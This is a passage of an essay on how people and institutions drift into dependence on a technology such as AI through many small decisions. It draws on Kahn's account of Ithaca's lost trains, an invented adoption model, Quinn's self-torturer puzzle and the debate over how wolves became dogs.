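# How dependence on AI can build up without anyone deciding to depend

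## How small decisions can add up to dependence

A person or an institution depends on a technology when losing it would do serious harm. People sometimes choose to depend on one, as when a city gives up its wells for a single reservoir. But they often become dependent without deciding to, by using something convenient for one task, then another, and letting the older way of working lapse until going back is no longer practical. Artificial intelligence (AI) can easily lead to this because a worker or an office can hand over small tasks one by one and lose little each time.

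The process is much older than AI. Economists have described it in markets, ecologists have described it in the loss of wetlands, and philosophers have devised puzzles about it. Some biologists think wolves began to turn into dogs in a similar way, through the commensal pathway, in which animals feed near people long before anyone controls their breeding.

### Reliance and dependence

A woman starts storing telephone numbers in her mobile phone. At first she still knows the important ones by heart and keeps a paper address book in a drawer. She has *reliance* on the phone, meaning that she uses it for the task but could still manage another way without too much trouble. Ten years later she knows no number but her own, and half the people in the address book have moved. If the phone breaks on the night her child needs collecting from a strange town, she cannot reach anybody. Her reliance has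 become *dependence*, meaning that losing the phone would cause serious harm because the alternatives are gone or would take too long to restore.

The *exit cost* is the money, time and lost output she would need to stop using the phone for this purpose and restore another way of working. While the phone works, she would need an evening to copy out numbers. Once it has broken, she may need a week of asking around. So the exit cost depends on when she stops, and it tends to be lowest when she has least reason to think about it.

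A *fallback* is another way of doing a task that someone keeps ready in case the usual way fails. An up-to-date list in her purse would be a fallback. The address book in the drawer was not a fallback, though it looked like one, because nobody had kept it ready.

*Drift* is a large change that happens through small steps, without anyone deciding on the whole change. The woman decided to save each number, but she never decided to stop knowing them.

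How often people use a tool is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Someone can use a phone a hundred times a day and still carry a paper list as a backup, while someone else depends on a fire extinguisher that has hung untouched for years. Reliance usually doesn't turn into dependence on a particular day, because there is no sharp line between a tolerable loss and a serious one. This makes the drift into dependence hard to stop, even for someone who can see it happening.

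### What "no decision" can mean

"Nobody decided" may mean that nobody with authority approved any of the steps. For example, a clerk starts pasting letters into a free chatbot and a colleague copies the habit, but their manager does not know. The remedy here is to find out how staff are using AI.

People may approve every step towards dependence without anyone approving the overall result. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, by the ecologist William Odum (1982), describes a similar pattern in the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. No one planned the loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have favoured preservation if asked, but owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, one decision at a time. In the Florida Everglades, people gradually added drainage canals, roads,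 retirement villages and wells for Miami, and nobody chose the weaker flow of water and the hotter fires that followed. In such cases, knowing about each step does not help unless somebody adds them up.

When people say that no one decided to depend on AI, they may also mean that a body with power over the whole organization approved the dependence only after it already existed. For example, a board might sign a company-wide contract for a tool that every department already uses. This kind of case is the easiest to miss afterwards, because the signed contract looks like a record of a choice. The board could formally have refused, but the tool had been getting harder to give up for years, so the board did not face the same choice it would have faced in an earlier vote.

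Real cases mix these. In the best-known one, a passenger railway in New York State, small decisions added up to a result that nobody chose, and an official approved it at the end.

### The passenger trains at Ithaca

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, gave the process its usual name in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". The idea came to him when Ithaca, Cornell's home city, lost its passenger trains. In his account, the railway had been the only reliable way in and out of the city, running in all weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), so people travelled by car, bus or the local airline when they could and otherwise took the train.

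Each traveller was choosing how to make one trip. No single trip could determine whether the line survived, so it would have been odd for anyone to consider the railway's future when deciding whether to drive to New York on a clear Friday. The railroad company had to make the larger decision of whether to run passenger trains at all, and it did so by adding up the fares. But the fares reflected only the trips people took, not what it was worth to travellers to know that a train would be there in a snowstorm.

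Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with the large outcome X, it is "not necessarily true" that the same hundred would have voted for X (quoted in Futility Closet). Each time travellers chose the car, they made it slightly less likely that the train would survive, but they chose on the assumption that it would still be there. Nobody asked them how much they would pay each year to keep the service running, whether or not they travelled. As a test, Kahn proposed asking each person in the cities on the line how much they would pledge regularly in prepaid tickets. If the pledges exceeded what people actually spent on fares, the market had failed them to that extent.

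The train was the travellers' fallback, though Kahn did not use that word. They could rely on cars, buses and planes without much risk because they could still take the train if those failed. Once the train service ended, they depended on open roads and good flying weather, even though nobody was driving more than before. A fallback is hard to fund by charging per trip, because most of its value comes from being available on days when people do not use it.

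Newspaper reports from the time confirm much of this, though they show more deliberate decisions than the short version of the story suggests. The closure is usually dated to May 1959, when the Lehigh Valley Railroad withdrew its most famous train, the Black Diamond. The Evening Times' *The Black Diamond Dies* (1959) described a "motley smattering of customers aboard" on the last day, which the conductor called about normal. But Ithaca kept a train for nearly two more years. According to a railway enthusiast's list, *Lehigh Valley Railroad Passenger Service Discontinuances*, the Maple Leaf moved to the Ithaca route two weeks after the Black Diamond was withdrawn and made its last run on 3 February 1961.

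The same list shows that the company, like the travellers, took a long series of small steps, in its case by cutting service. It dropped the Ithaca to New York sleeping car in 1956. The Black Diamond lost its dining car west of Wilkes-Barre in 1955 and its parlour car in its last months, and ended with one coach and a café lounge besides the baggage and mail cars. Empty seats gave the company a reason to cut service, and the cuts presumably gave travellers another reason to drive. It is hard to say now which had the greater effect.

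There was also a formal decision at the end. Under a federal law of 1958, a railroad could end a train by giving notice, unless the federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, stepped in. In this case the commission ordered the company to keep its passenger trains for up to four months beyond 12 January, the date on which it had proposed to stop, while it investigated, according to Time's *Red-Ink Express*. Four trains then continued on trial through 1959 and 1960. About 700 passengers a day used them, which the commission judged inadequate, and the company lost $3,570,933 in 1958 and $1,583,999 in 1959. These figures come from a St. Catharines Standard report that survives alongside the Geneva Times' *Last of the Railroad* (1961). Trains' *A train worth remembering* (2021) reports that the company's own managers spoke of $4 million a year. According to Times News' *On this date*,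 the company announced on 1 February 1961, with the commission's approval, that the last trains would run that Friday, two days later, which its president said would "give our patrons a chance to readjust".

Somebody did decide to end Ithaca's train service, and had figures to base the decision on. It is still a case of drift because most travellers had already stopped taking the train by 1961, and the ruling reportedly rested on thin traffic, which is a count of trips taken. None of these reports mentions anyone asking the towns what they would give to keep a train they seldom rode.

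People might not have pledged enough to keep the trains, and the evidence that they would have is weaker than the case's fame suggests. Odum wrote that most of Ithaca's inhabitants would have preferred to keep the trains, but he cited only Kahn's essay, and Kahn based the claim on his own introspection when he set out the pledge test. Judging by the 1959 loss, people along the whole line would have had to pay about $1.6 million a year on top of their fares. Perhaps they would have. But the company's general counsel pointed to cars and aircraft, and to two rival railroads whose trains between New York and Buffalo were one and a half to two hours faster, so at least through passengers had another train to take. Kahn's reasoning about small choices holds however much people would have pledged. Ithaca illustrates that reasoning, but the case doesn't show how much the trains were worth to the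 people who lost them.

### Twelve departments and one tool

In this invented example, an organisation has twelve departments, and each can save $10,000 a year by handing one task to the same outside tool. The tool may fail, or its supplier may withdraw it. If k departments use the tool, the expected yearly cost of losing it is k² thousand dollars, which is the chance of losing it in any one year multiplied by the damage the loss would do.

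The expected loss grows faster than the number of users because a department that still works the old way can lend staff and know-how to one that is stranded, and each new user leaves one fewer department able to help. We can model each user's expected loss as 1, plus 1 for every other department that would be stranded at the same time. With k users, each has an expected loss of k, so the total is k². Subtracting this from the total gain of 10k leaves the organisation with a net gain of 10k − k².

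| Departments using the tool | Yearly saving | Expected yearly cost of loss | Net gain | Cost added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 11 |
| 9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 19 |
| 12 | 120 | 144 | −24 | 23 |

A manager choosing for the whole organisation lets departments join as long as each new one adds more in savings than in cost. The fifth adds 10 in savings and 9 in cost, but the sixth would add 11 in cost, so the manager stops at five, for a net gain of 25.

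Now suppose the departments choose for themselves, one after another, and the users split the expected cost equally. The ninth department to join saves 10 and bears a share of 9, so it joins. The tenth would break even, so it might or might not join. Adoption therefore stops at nine or ten users, and the total net gain falls to 9 or zero, respectively, even though no department has miscalculated. The ninth bears only 9 of the 17 it adds to the total cost. The other 8 falls on the eight departments already using the tool, 1 on each.

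Suppose instead that each department counts only the cost of 1 it would bear as the sole user. Then joining always looks like a gain of 9, so all twelve join and the organisation loses 24 a year. If the head office added up the departments' own estimates, it would believe it was gaining 108.

There are two separate faults. In the last case the departments cannot see the cost, and better accounts would help with that. But better accounts alone would only bring the number down from twelve to nine or ten, because even a department that sees its own share has no reason to count what it adds to everyone else's.

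The cost of leaving then keeps departments using the tool. With all twelve using it, each department loses 2 a year. If one department discovers this, but restoring its old way of working has a one-time cost of 20, it would take ten years to recover that cost. The organisation as a whole would gain 13 a year from the same exit and recover the cost in under two years, but the department makes the decision based on its own gain of 2 a year.

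No evidence shows that the harm from losing a real tool is proportional to the square of the number of users. The example depends on losses compounding when many users fail together, which would need to be checked in each case.

An obvious response is to give the choice to the manager who stops at five. Odum recommended something similar for the environment, with stronger and better protected upper levels of decision-making, but admitted that such bodies get caught up in their own bureaucracy and leave decisions to the lower levels by default. *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a Living Economics teaching note on Kahn, similarly concedes that only government can put the large choice to voters, and that special interests or a lack of foresight often keep it from offering the right one. Even a competent and fully informed upper level would face a deeper difficulty.

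### How a single chooser can drift

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try out and compare the settings. The dial then returns to where it was, and he must either stay there or advance by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, but he can never reverse it.

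The self-torturer cannot feel the difference between one setting on his device and the next, so he always prefers the next one up, which pays $10,000 more. If he moves up one setting every week, after about nineteen years he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to have the device off. His preferences are *intransitive* because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way. His examples, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), include the extra bite that makes nobody visibly fatter, pleasant smoking that can lead to lung cancer, and enjoyable idle moments that add up to a wasted life.

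This case has neither of the faults found in the twelve departments. The man bears all the harm himself, and he knows from the first week where turning the dial leads. He can still drift, because each step has an obvious benefit and a harm too small to notice.

Quinn's example depends largely on the ban on going back. If the person turning the dial could freely turn it down again, he could turn it up until it hurt and then reverse. Quinn's rules make that impossible from the first week. With most technologies, going back is easy at first and gets harder with use, so a person who says "we can always go back" is right at first and may keep saying it for some time after it is no longer true.

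The standard reply, which Quinn himself favoured, is that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. The exact setting can be more or less arbitrary, as long as it gives him an acceptable mix of money and pain. When he reaches it, he finally has a reason to refuse the next $10,000, because he planned to stop there. Quinn argued that he shouldn't then change his mind without new information, because a reasonable plan still binds if it correctly anticipated the facts. Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, argued that the man can foresee regretting it if he abandons the plan, since giving up one limit will probably lead him to give up the next.

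White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, reviews these answers and finds them incomplete. If the man never makes a plan, trusts himself to stop in time, and ends at 1,000, he has plainly gone wrong without breaking any plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose account White also discusses, ask what mistake someone makes if she plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. On their view, the man's aim of a fairly pain-free life is vague in the same way as the aim of writing a good book. No particular hour of work is necessary to the book, but an author who skips every hour won't write one. Similarly, each turn of the dial can be reasonable even though the whole series is not. White proposes judging the man by the plan it would have been reasonable for him to make, whether or not he made it.

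*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a post on Philosophy, et cetera, denies that there is a puzzle. It argues that if 0 and 1,000 feel different, some of the steps between them must make the pain worse, even though the man cannot tell which. There is then a best place to stop, and he faces an ordinary choice under uncertainty. One commenter objected that this changes the case, since Quinn's man cares only about differences he could detect by some comparison, and Quinn stipulates that there are none between neighbouring settings.

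The practical advice for institutions is less contested than the theory. Even White, who rejects the plan as an explanation of the man's mistake, accepts that it is reasonable advice for avoiding it. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a committee that reviews each new use of a tool on its merits could approve every one, without any single approval being a mistake, and still end up more dependent than it would have agreed to be. An arbitrary limit, like the planner's 26, is also easy to argue upwards by one. Unlike the man with the dial, an institution can make a named person, other than the one collecting the $10,000, responsible for the stopping point. This is part of the idea behind a checkpoint, a point fixed in advance at which someone must decide whether reliance may continue or grow.

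### When drift does good

None of this shows that drift is bad. People learn languages and build up savings in small steps, mostly without deciding on a total, and few regret it. *What's wrong with economics*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, defends small decisions in general because people on the spot hold information that a central planner lacks, so many local choices can serve better than one large one. That point also applies to the organisation with twelve departments, whose manager needs to know the cost of losing the tool in order to stop at five. A manager who guesses wrong could forbid the tool altogether and give up 25 a year, or order all twelve departments to adopt it and lose the same 24 through a deliberate decision rather than drift.

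Unplanned adoption can also turn out well for the organisation. Suppose the expected cost of losing the tool were a quarter of k squared. The twelfth department would then add less than 6 in cost and save 10, so the best number of users would be twelve, with a net gain of 84. Departments that saw only their own small cost would all join, as before, and would reach the best result without anyone planning it. Even with the original numbers, the organisation gained from each of the first five departments to join.

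The same question applies to the real cases. Big Think illustrates Kahn's idea with Garrett, who grieves for the closing of local shops and then orders twenty books online in one evening. Perhaps he is a victim of small decisions, or perhaps he likes next-day delivery more than he likes bookshops, and his purchases show what he wants better than his grief does. Both are consistent with Kahn's argument, which is only that the sum of the purchases does not settle the question. At Ithaca, the people who gave up the train got journeys they preferred on most days of the year, and the railroad stopped losing well over a million dollars a year. The woman with the phone can reach hundreds of people whose numbers she would never have memorized, and carrying a written list of the important ones in her purse would remove most of the danger.

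Calling a particular drift harmful therefore requires evidence that losing what people have come to depend on would do serious damage, that no working fallback remains, and that the people affected would have chosen differently if someone had shown them the combined effect of their choices while they could still act on it. Kahn's account of winter travel makes the first two plausible for Ithaca, but for the third he offers only a guess about his neighbours.

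## How wolves became dogs: the commensal pathway and its critics

Dogs were the first domestic animals, and the only ones older than farming, so the hunters who lived beside the first half-tame wolves had never seen a domestic animal and had no reason to think one was possible. Alfred Kahn could imagine asking people along the railway whether they wanted to keep their trains, but nobody could have asked these hunters whether they wanted dogs. They had other reasons for whatever they did that helped turn wolves into dogs.

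Biologists mostly agree on that, but they disagree about who took the early steps. On one account, wolves began living near people for food, and people tolerated them. On the other, people took wolf pups from their dens and raised them as pets. The dispute matters because the dog is the standard example of the commensal pathway, and it would be a poor example if the first dogs were adopted pups.

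An organism is a *commensal* if it benefits from living alongside another species without appreciably helping or harming it. A sparrow that eats crumbs under a café table is a commensal of the customers. In a *mutualism*, both species benefit, as when a shepherd feeds a dog that guards his sheep. Biologists have no agreed definition of domestication, but many treat it as a kind of mutualism. *Back to the Future*, a paper on wolf and dog behaviour, opens with a definition in which one species gains significant influence over another's breeding and care for many generations, and both benefit. So if dogs began as commensals, we need to explain how people came to benefit from the relationship too.

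### Zeder's three pathways

In 2012 the archaeologist Melinda Zeder proposed that animals entered domestication by three pathways. Larson and Fuller (2014), in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication*, used her scheme to sort the known cases.

On the commensal pathway, animals come to people for food. Cats followed the mice that had moved into early grain stores, guinea pigs in the Andes ate kitchen waste, and the junglefowl that became chickens picked through scraps, dung and harvest leftovers. Larson and Fuller place dogs on this pathway too.

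On the prey pathway, people hunt an animal and then begin to manage it. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent were killing mostly young males of several species and sparing the females, which would bear more young. Bones from one site in Israel suggest that hunters had badly depleted the local cattle and pigs before anyone domesticated them. Larson and Fuller infer that people on this pathway were trying to protect a shrinking supply of meat, and that domestication was as unintended as on the commensal pathway. They compare this process to the way early farmers became tied to their crops.

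Only the directed pathway starts with a plan. People who already kept domestic animals could imagine taming a wild horse, donkey or camel to carry loads. Even then the animal had to respond to breeding, and zebras never did. Most of today's domestic species were domesticated this way in the last few hundred years, including pet hamsters, which all descend from one pair of siblings caught in the Syrian Desert in 1930.

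### The commensal pathway, step by step

The commensal pathway begins with attraction, when bones and scraps left around a camp draw wild animals and their smaller prey. Animals that keep meeting people without being harmed become habituated and are slower to run away. Some then become commensals, living at least partly on what people leave. The relationship becomes a partnership when people start to benefit too, for example when the animals warn them that a stranger or large predator is near. Captivity and controlled breeding come only after this, once both sides have a reason to stay together.

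An animal can stop at any stage of this route. Rats have long lived on human food scraps without becoming partners to people, except for the few that people breed as pets or for laboratories. The order of the stages is a reconstruction, which Larson and Fuller give as part of Zeder's model, and no excavation has yet shown a wolf population passing from one stage to the next.

The early stages of domestication require selection for tameness, but nobody has to choose the tamer wolves. Suppose people leave a carcass outside their camp and two wolves smell it. One bolts when a person comes within 200 metres, and the other waits until the person is 50 metres away. The second wolf eats more often, so it is more likely to have living pups after a hard winter. If its calm is partly inherited, the next generation will contain slightly more wolves like it.

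A small advantage of this kind can add up. Suppose one wolf in a hundred is calm, calm wolves leave 2% more surviving young than nervous ones, and pups always take after their parents. The ratio of calm to nervous wolves then grows by 2% each generation, and calm wolves make up half the population after about 230 generations, or roughly 700 years if a generation takes three years.

The best-known evidence that tameness can be bred quickly comes from the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's work with silver foxes from fur farms. He put a hand into each cage and bred only from the foxes that reacted least aggressively. Over forty years the line became tame, and many of the foxes also developed piebald coats, drooping ears and shorter snouts, although he had not selected for them. Biologists call this cluster of traits the *domestication syndrome*.

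Belyaev deliberately chose which foxes to breed, so his experiment shows what selection for tameness can do, but not that scavenging would select for tameness. The changes in the foxes' appearance are also less clear than they once seemed. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports, from small samples, that skull shape differed more between wild and ordinary farmed foxes than between ordinary farmed foxes and the tame line. Much of the change in skull shape had therefore happened before selection for tameness began in 1959.

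### How a population can split while it still interbreeds

My invented example was too simple because its wolf pups always took after their parents. In reality, a calm wolf would often mate with a nervous one, and their pups would tend to fall somewhere in between. Scavenging wolves might have kept merging back into the wild population because no mountain range or sea separated them. Larson and Fuller accept that the commensal account must explain both how the two groups became different and why interbreeding did not undo the difference.

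Their answer relies on *ecotypes*, populations of one species that have adapted to different ways of living. In North America, some wolves migrate with the caribou they eat, while others hold territories in the northern forest. The two groups share ground for part of the year and sometimes interbreed, yet they differ in their genes and coat colour. Arctic foxes have also divided into populations that live on lemmings and populations that live on the coast. Killer whale populations have such specialised diets that some biologists want to class them as several species.

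A group of Ice Age wolves might have followed bands of hunters, as other wolves follow caribou, and slowly become a distinct population. The caribou comparison makes this plausible, but nobody has found the remains of such a population. The comparison also gives little indication of how long the split would take, and the time needed was a standard objection to the whole account.

### A simulation of 15,000 years

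In *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (2025), Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues tested that objection with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which individual animals follow simple rules. The simulation covered 15,000 years, from roughly 30,000 to 15,000 years ago.

Each animal in the model has an age, a sex and a tolerance of humans, t, from 0 for the most wolf-like to 1 for the most dog-like. The run starts with 500 animals, most of them with low tolerance, and enough food for 500. Some of the food is wild and the rest comes from people, whose share stays at 15% in one version of the model and rises steadily from zero to 30% in another.

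Every year the animals first compete for the human food. More tolerant animals tend to get a turn sooner, and an animal that gets a turn succeeds with probability t. Those that miss out try for wild food, where less tolerant animals tend to go sooner and the chance of success is 1 − t. An animal that gets neither starves. Some of the rest die of other causes, and the survivors may breed. A pup's tolerance usually lies between its parents' values, with a little random variation, but one pup in a hundred is a mutant whose tolerance can be anything from 0 to 1.

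These rules disadvantage animals in the middle. An animal that gets one try at each kind of food fails at both with probability t(1 − t), which is 9% when t is 0.1 or 0.9 and 25% when t is 0.5. We might therefore expect the population to divide into specialists on its own.

The population never split when mates paired at random. Very tolerant animals were rare at first, so they usually mated with wary ones, and most of their pups had intermediate tolerance. The population split only when Elzinga and colleagues added a mate preference, so that a female considered only males whose tolerance was within 0.2 of her own and favoured the most similar of those.

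The team counted a run as split only if a statistical test found more than one cluster of tolerance values for 1,500 consecutive years. With mate preference on and the other settings at their defaults, 74.2% of runs split, half of them by about year 8,000. When the team kept mate preference on but varied the other settings widely, only 6.7% of runs split. Those ranges included settings where people supplied as little as 1% of the food, or where only one pup in a thousand was a mutant.

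Nobody knows which settings match the Ice Age, so neither percentage is the probability that dogs arose this way. The model was used to test only the objection that there was too little time. Its results suggest that time alone does not rule out the scavenging account, provided that wolves tended to mate with others of similar tolerance. Elzinga and colleagues do not show that ancient wolves had this preference. Wolves that fed around the same camps might have met and mated with each other more often anyway, which could have had a similar effect. But the model does not include wolves' locations, and the researchers say that adding them could make a split either easier or harder.

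The amount of human food was also among the strongest influences on whether the population split, how soon it did, and how long the split lasted. Elzinga and colleagues therefore concede that critics who think people left too little food may have a good case.

### The case for adopted pups

Serpell (2021) makes the fullest version of that case in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, which calls the scavenging account untenable. He cites estimates that the inhabited parts of the Old World held between 2 and 12 people per 100 square kilometres at the height of the last Ice Age. A wolf may need up to six or seven pounds of high-protein food a day to breed successfully. If five wolves had lived entirely on what people threw away within 100 square kilometres, each person would have had to discard more than a kilogram of good food every day at the highest density, and about seven kilograms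 at the lowest.

That arithmetic rules out wolves that lived on scraps alone, at least where people were spread so evenly. The objection is weaker if the wolves hunted for most of the year and ate scraps in a bad winter, or if people gathered at a few rich hunting sites. Large heaps of mammoth bones in central and eastern Europe may be the remains of successful hunts, though some archaeologists think people collected the bones for building. But the simulation suggests that the less food wolves got from people, the weaker the selection for tolerance would have been.

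Serpell adds that recent hunter-gatherers tend to be careful with animal remains. The Koyukon of Alaska, for example, believe that wasting an animal brings bad luck or illness, and they store meat where scavengers cannot reach it. This is weaker evidence than the population figures, because people in the Ice Age may have had different customs.

He also doubts that people would have let bold wolves stay. Losing its fear of people doesn't make an animal friendly, and may make it more dangerous than one that runs. In Algonquin Park in Canada, four wolves attacked people five times between 1987 and 2000, after campers had fed them for weeks or months. Parents in an Ice Age camp would presumably have driven such animals off or killed them.

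In *An assessment of current wolf Canis lupus domestication hypotheses*, Mech and Janssens (2022) raise almost the opposite objection. They argue that wolves are too afraid of people to have moved in, and that this fear alone counts strongly against the scavenging account. The two objections conflict, since the wolves at Algonquin lost their fear fairly quickly once people fed them. Modern wolves may also be a poor guide to their ancestors, because herders have persecuted wolves for thousands of years, which, as Serpell points out, may have made the survivors warier. He uses the point to defend the idea that people could raise wolf pups, but it helps the scavenging account just as much.

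The alternative goes back to Francis Galton, who noted in 1865 that travellers all over the world had met people who caught young wild animals and kept them as pets. Serpell thinks Ice Age hunters did the same with wolves. Wolf pups form their main social bonds in roughly the first three weeks of life, so people would have had to take them very young or handle them often in the den. Recent hunter-gatherers have raised wolves and other wild canids, and some women have breast-fed the pups. Most of the animals would have wandered off once grown. The friendliest might have stayed and bred, and people would have favoured the friendliest of their young.

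Adult wolves eat a lot, which makes them hard to feed as pets. To explain how people could have fed them, Serpell draws on work suggesting that northern hunters had protein to spare in winter. People can get only about a fifth of their energy from protein, so hunters could have given lean meat to wolves without going short themselves.

Mech and Janssens think both accounts usually fail to explain why tame wolves might have stayed apart from wild ones. They suggest that a wolf that people feed has little reason to leave, and that its most likely mate is another wolf that people have raised. This would keep tame and wild wolves apart, as mate preference does in the simulation.

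The adoption account also has a gap, because many peoples keep wild pets but very few have domesticated an animal. Aboriginal Australians regularly took dingo pups from the wild and cherished them, but most of the dingoes left when they grew up, and people found new pups. *The Role of Socialisation in the Taming and Management of Wild Dingoes* (2022) and *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (2023) both draw on this relationship in discussing how dogs began, and the earlier paper reports growing support for the adoption account. The dingo example shows that hunter-gatherers can routinely raise wild canids, but also that people can do so for a very long time without producing a domestic animal.

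I find the adoption account stronger on how wolves became sociable with people, but neither account convinces me on how the first dogs became a separate population. In the adoption account, people chose individual pups but did not plan to make dogs, and Serpell describes the outcome as an accident of pet keeping. So on either account, nobody planned the dog's domestication. But if Serpell is right, dogs no longer show that an animal can get most of the way to domestication just by feeding near people, and the evidence for that would have to come from cats and chickens.

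### What old bones and DNA leave open

Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues (2025), in *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island*, examined two canids from a cave on Stora Karlsö, a Baltic island of about 2.5 square kilometres some 80 kilometres from the Swedish mainland. One lived about 4,700 years ago and the other about 3,200 years ago. Their DNA was that of wolves, with no clear sign of dog ancestry. Both had eaten a lot of seafood. The later one was small, with a damaged foreleg and less genetic diversity than any of the 72 other ancient wolves in the comparison. The team thought people had probably brought wolves to the island and kept them there.

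Although Mech and Janssens favour the adoption account, they argued in a letter that the wolves had more likely reached the island by themselves. Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Janssens and Mech*, answered that the southern Baltic rarely freezes well enough for wolves to cross, and that the island has no shallow rivers where a wolf could easily catch fish. They still favour human involvement, but accept that they cannot rule out a natural arrival. Even if people kept these wolves, it was more than ten thousand years after the first known dogs. People who already have dogs may well think of taming a wolf, so the find cannot show how people without dogs behaved.

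Until March 2026, the oldest dog confirmed from nuclear DNA was about 10,900 years old. Two papers published that month identified much older dogs. In *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) identified a dog from Pınarbaşı in Türkiye that lived about 15,800 years ago and another from Gough's Cave in Britain that lived about 14,300 years ago. In *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026) tested 216 canid remains, could tell dog from wolf in 141 of them, and found a dog in Switzerland from about 14,200 years ago. Several older remains once identified as dogs, including one from about 34,000 years ago at Goyet in Belgium, have turned out to be wolves.

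Using new genomes, Marsh and colleagues found that dogs in western Eurasia have taken on little or no wolf ancestry in more than 15,000 years of living near wolves, apart from some mixing in the Near East. This changes part of the problem that Larson and Fuller set out in 2014, when they assumed that early dogs and wolves had often interbred. Pigs and cattle, by contrast, interbred extensively with their wild relatives when people brought them to Europe. Something was already limiting interbreeding between dogs and wolves by the time of these early dogs. Marsh and colleagues leave the cause open, but it could have been a preference for similar mates, or people feeding their dogs and keeping them close.

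It is also unclear how the dogs got their food. The chemistry of the bones at Pınarbaşı suggests that the dogs there ate fish, and the people probably caught small fish in nets. But the bones would have much the same chemistry whether the dogs stole fish heads from a rubbish heap or ate from people's hands.

Bergström and colleagues found that the Swiss dog shares ancestry with dogs all over the world, so European dogs did not come wholly from a separate domestication. It was already genetically closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, which means dogs had begun to diversify before it lived. The researchers think domestication probably happened several thousand years earlier, but cannot say where or how many times. Krishna Veeramah, a geneticist who did not work on either paper, says in *Humans have been hanging out with dogs for even longer* (Brookshire 2026) that it probably happened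 much earlier and outside Europe. The genomes therefore date from after the stages that Serpell and the supporters of scavenging disagree about.

### City raccoons and short snouts

Biologists can't observe the early stages of domestication in wolves, so some look for them in animals that live around people now. In *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether raccoons in cities have begun to show the domestication syndrome. They searched 19,495 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where the public posts pictures of wildlife, for raccoons in clear profile. They measured the snout as a share of the head and found that it was 3.56% shorter in urban raccoons than in rural ones.

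Newspaper reports that raccoons were becoming pets rested on less evidence than the number of photographs suggests. Only 249 photographs showed a head that the team could measure, and only 38 of those came from rural counties. The main analysis used 172 recent pictures and found a barely significant difference in snouts between urban and rural raccoons (p = 0.045). County type, climate and latitude together explained about 5% of the variation in snouts. "Urban" meant any metropolitan county, so some of the urban raccoons may have lived in woods.

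Snouts can also shorten for other reasons. The team found that raccoons in warmer climates had shorter snouts. Their analysis accounted for regional climate, but not for cities being warmer than the surrounding countryside. Brookshire raised this in *Raccoons*, a newsletter post about the study, and Raffaela Lesch, who led the work, replied that heat is part of what makes a place urban. That is fair, but a raccoon can adapt to heat without adapting to people. In mice, body size also seems to matter. *Body Size and Cranial Shape Differentiation in Urban and Rural House Mice* (2026) reports that city mice in three American metropolitan areas were smaller than country mice, and that most of the difference in skull shape was associated with size.

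Even a real difference in snouts would be weak evidence of domestication. According to *The taming of the neural crest*, most domesticated mammals show only some of the traits in the domestication syndrome. The geneticist Lachie Scarsbrook, quoted in *Raccoons*, points out that pugs and borzois are both domestic, but only pugs have short snouts. Biologists also disagree about what causes the syndrome. Apostolov and colleagues favour the idea that selection for tameness alters the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that helps to form the face and coat. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* argues for a different cause.

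Adam Wilkins, who first proposed the neural crest explanation, told Scientific American that the raccoon result fits similar observations of urban foxes and mice. Lesch, more cautious than the headlines, calls the study one small piece of the puzzle and says that raccoons are still wild animals which, at most, might be at the very start of a process that takes thousands of years. Her team did not test how the raccoons behave towards people, or whether the shorter snouts are inherited. Raccoons that raid bins have reached the commensal stage, in which they benefit from living near people but people do not yet benefit from them.

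### Whether dogs can go back

A wolf at the edge of a camp could leave at any time and hunt as its parents had. Some of the dogs descended from such wolves cannot do that, though it is surprisingly hard to say how many.

Millions of dogs roam free in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Serpell, drawing on other people's field studies, reports that so many die young that many of these populations barely keep up their numbers unless owned dogs join them. This suggests that dogs do badly when nobody looks after them. But free-roaming dogs mostly eat human refuse, so we can't infer from their difficulties how they would manage without either owners or refuse.

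Dingoes are better evidence that dogs can live without people. Bergström and colleagues count them among the world's dogs, and they live and breed wild in Australia. The pups that Aboriginal people tamed could return to the bush as adults because they had a wild population to rejoin. An abandoned pet in a city has no wild population to join and has never learned to hunt.

Surviving in the wild would not turn a dog back into a wolf. Researchers have often treated the return of feral animals, the descendants of domestic animals that live without human care, to the wild as domestication in reverse. But *From wild to domestic and in between*, a 2025 study of rabbits, describes the evidence that feral animals regain the form of their wild ancestors as limited and mixed. Some of the changes in dogs are genetic. Bergström and colleagues found that dogs have about a third less genetic diversity than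 the wolves of the late Ice Age, and that the Swiss dog of 14,200 years ago had already lost that diversity. Living wild would not restore it quickly. Breeding with wolves could, but dogs in western Eurasia have seldom bred with them.

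## Satellite timing: how essential services came to share one weak signal

Unlike the domestication of wolves, the growth of satellite timing is well documented. Engineers and officials warned in writing about dependence while it was still growing, so this case can show whether warnings are enough to stop it.

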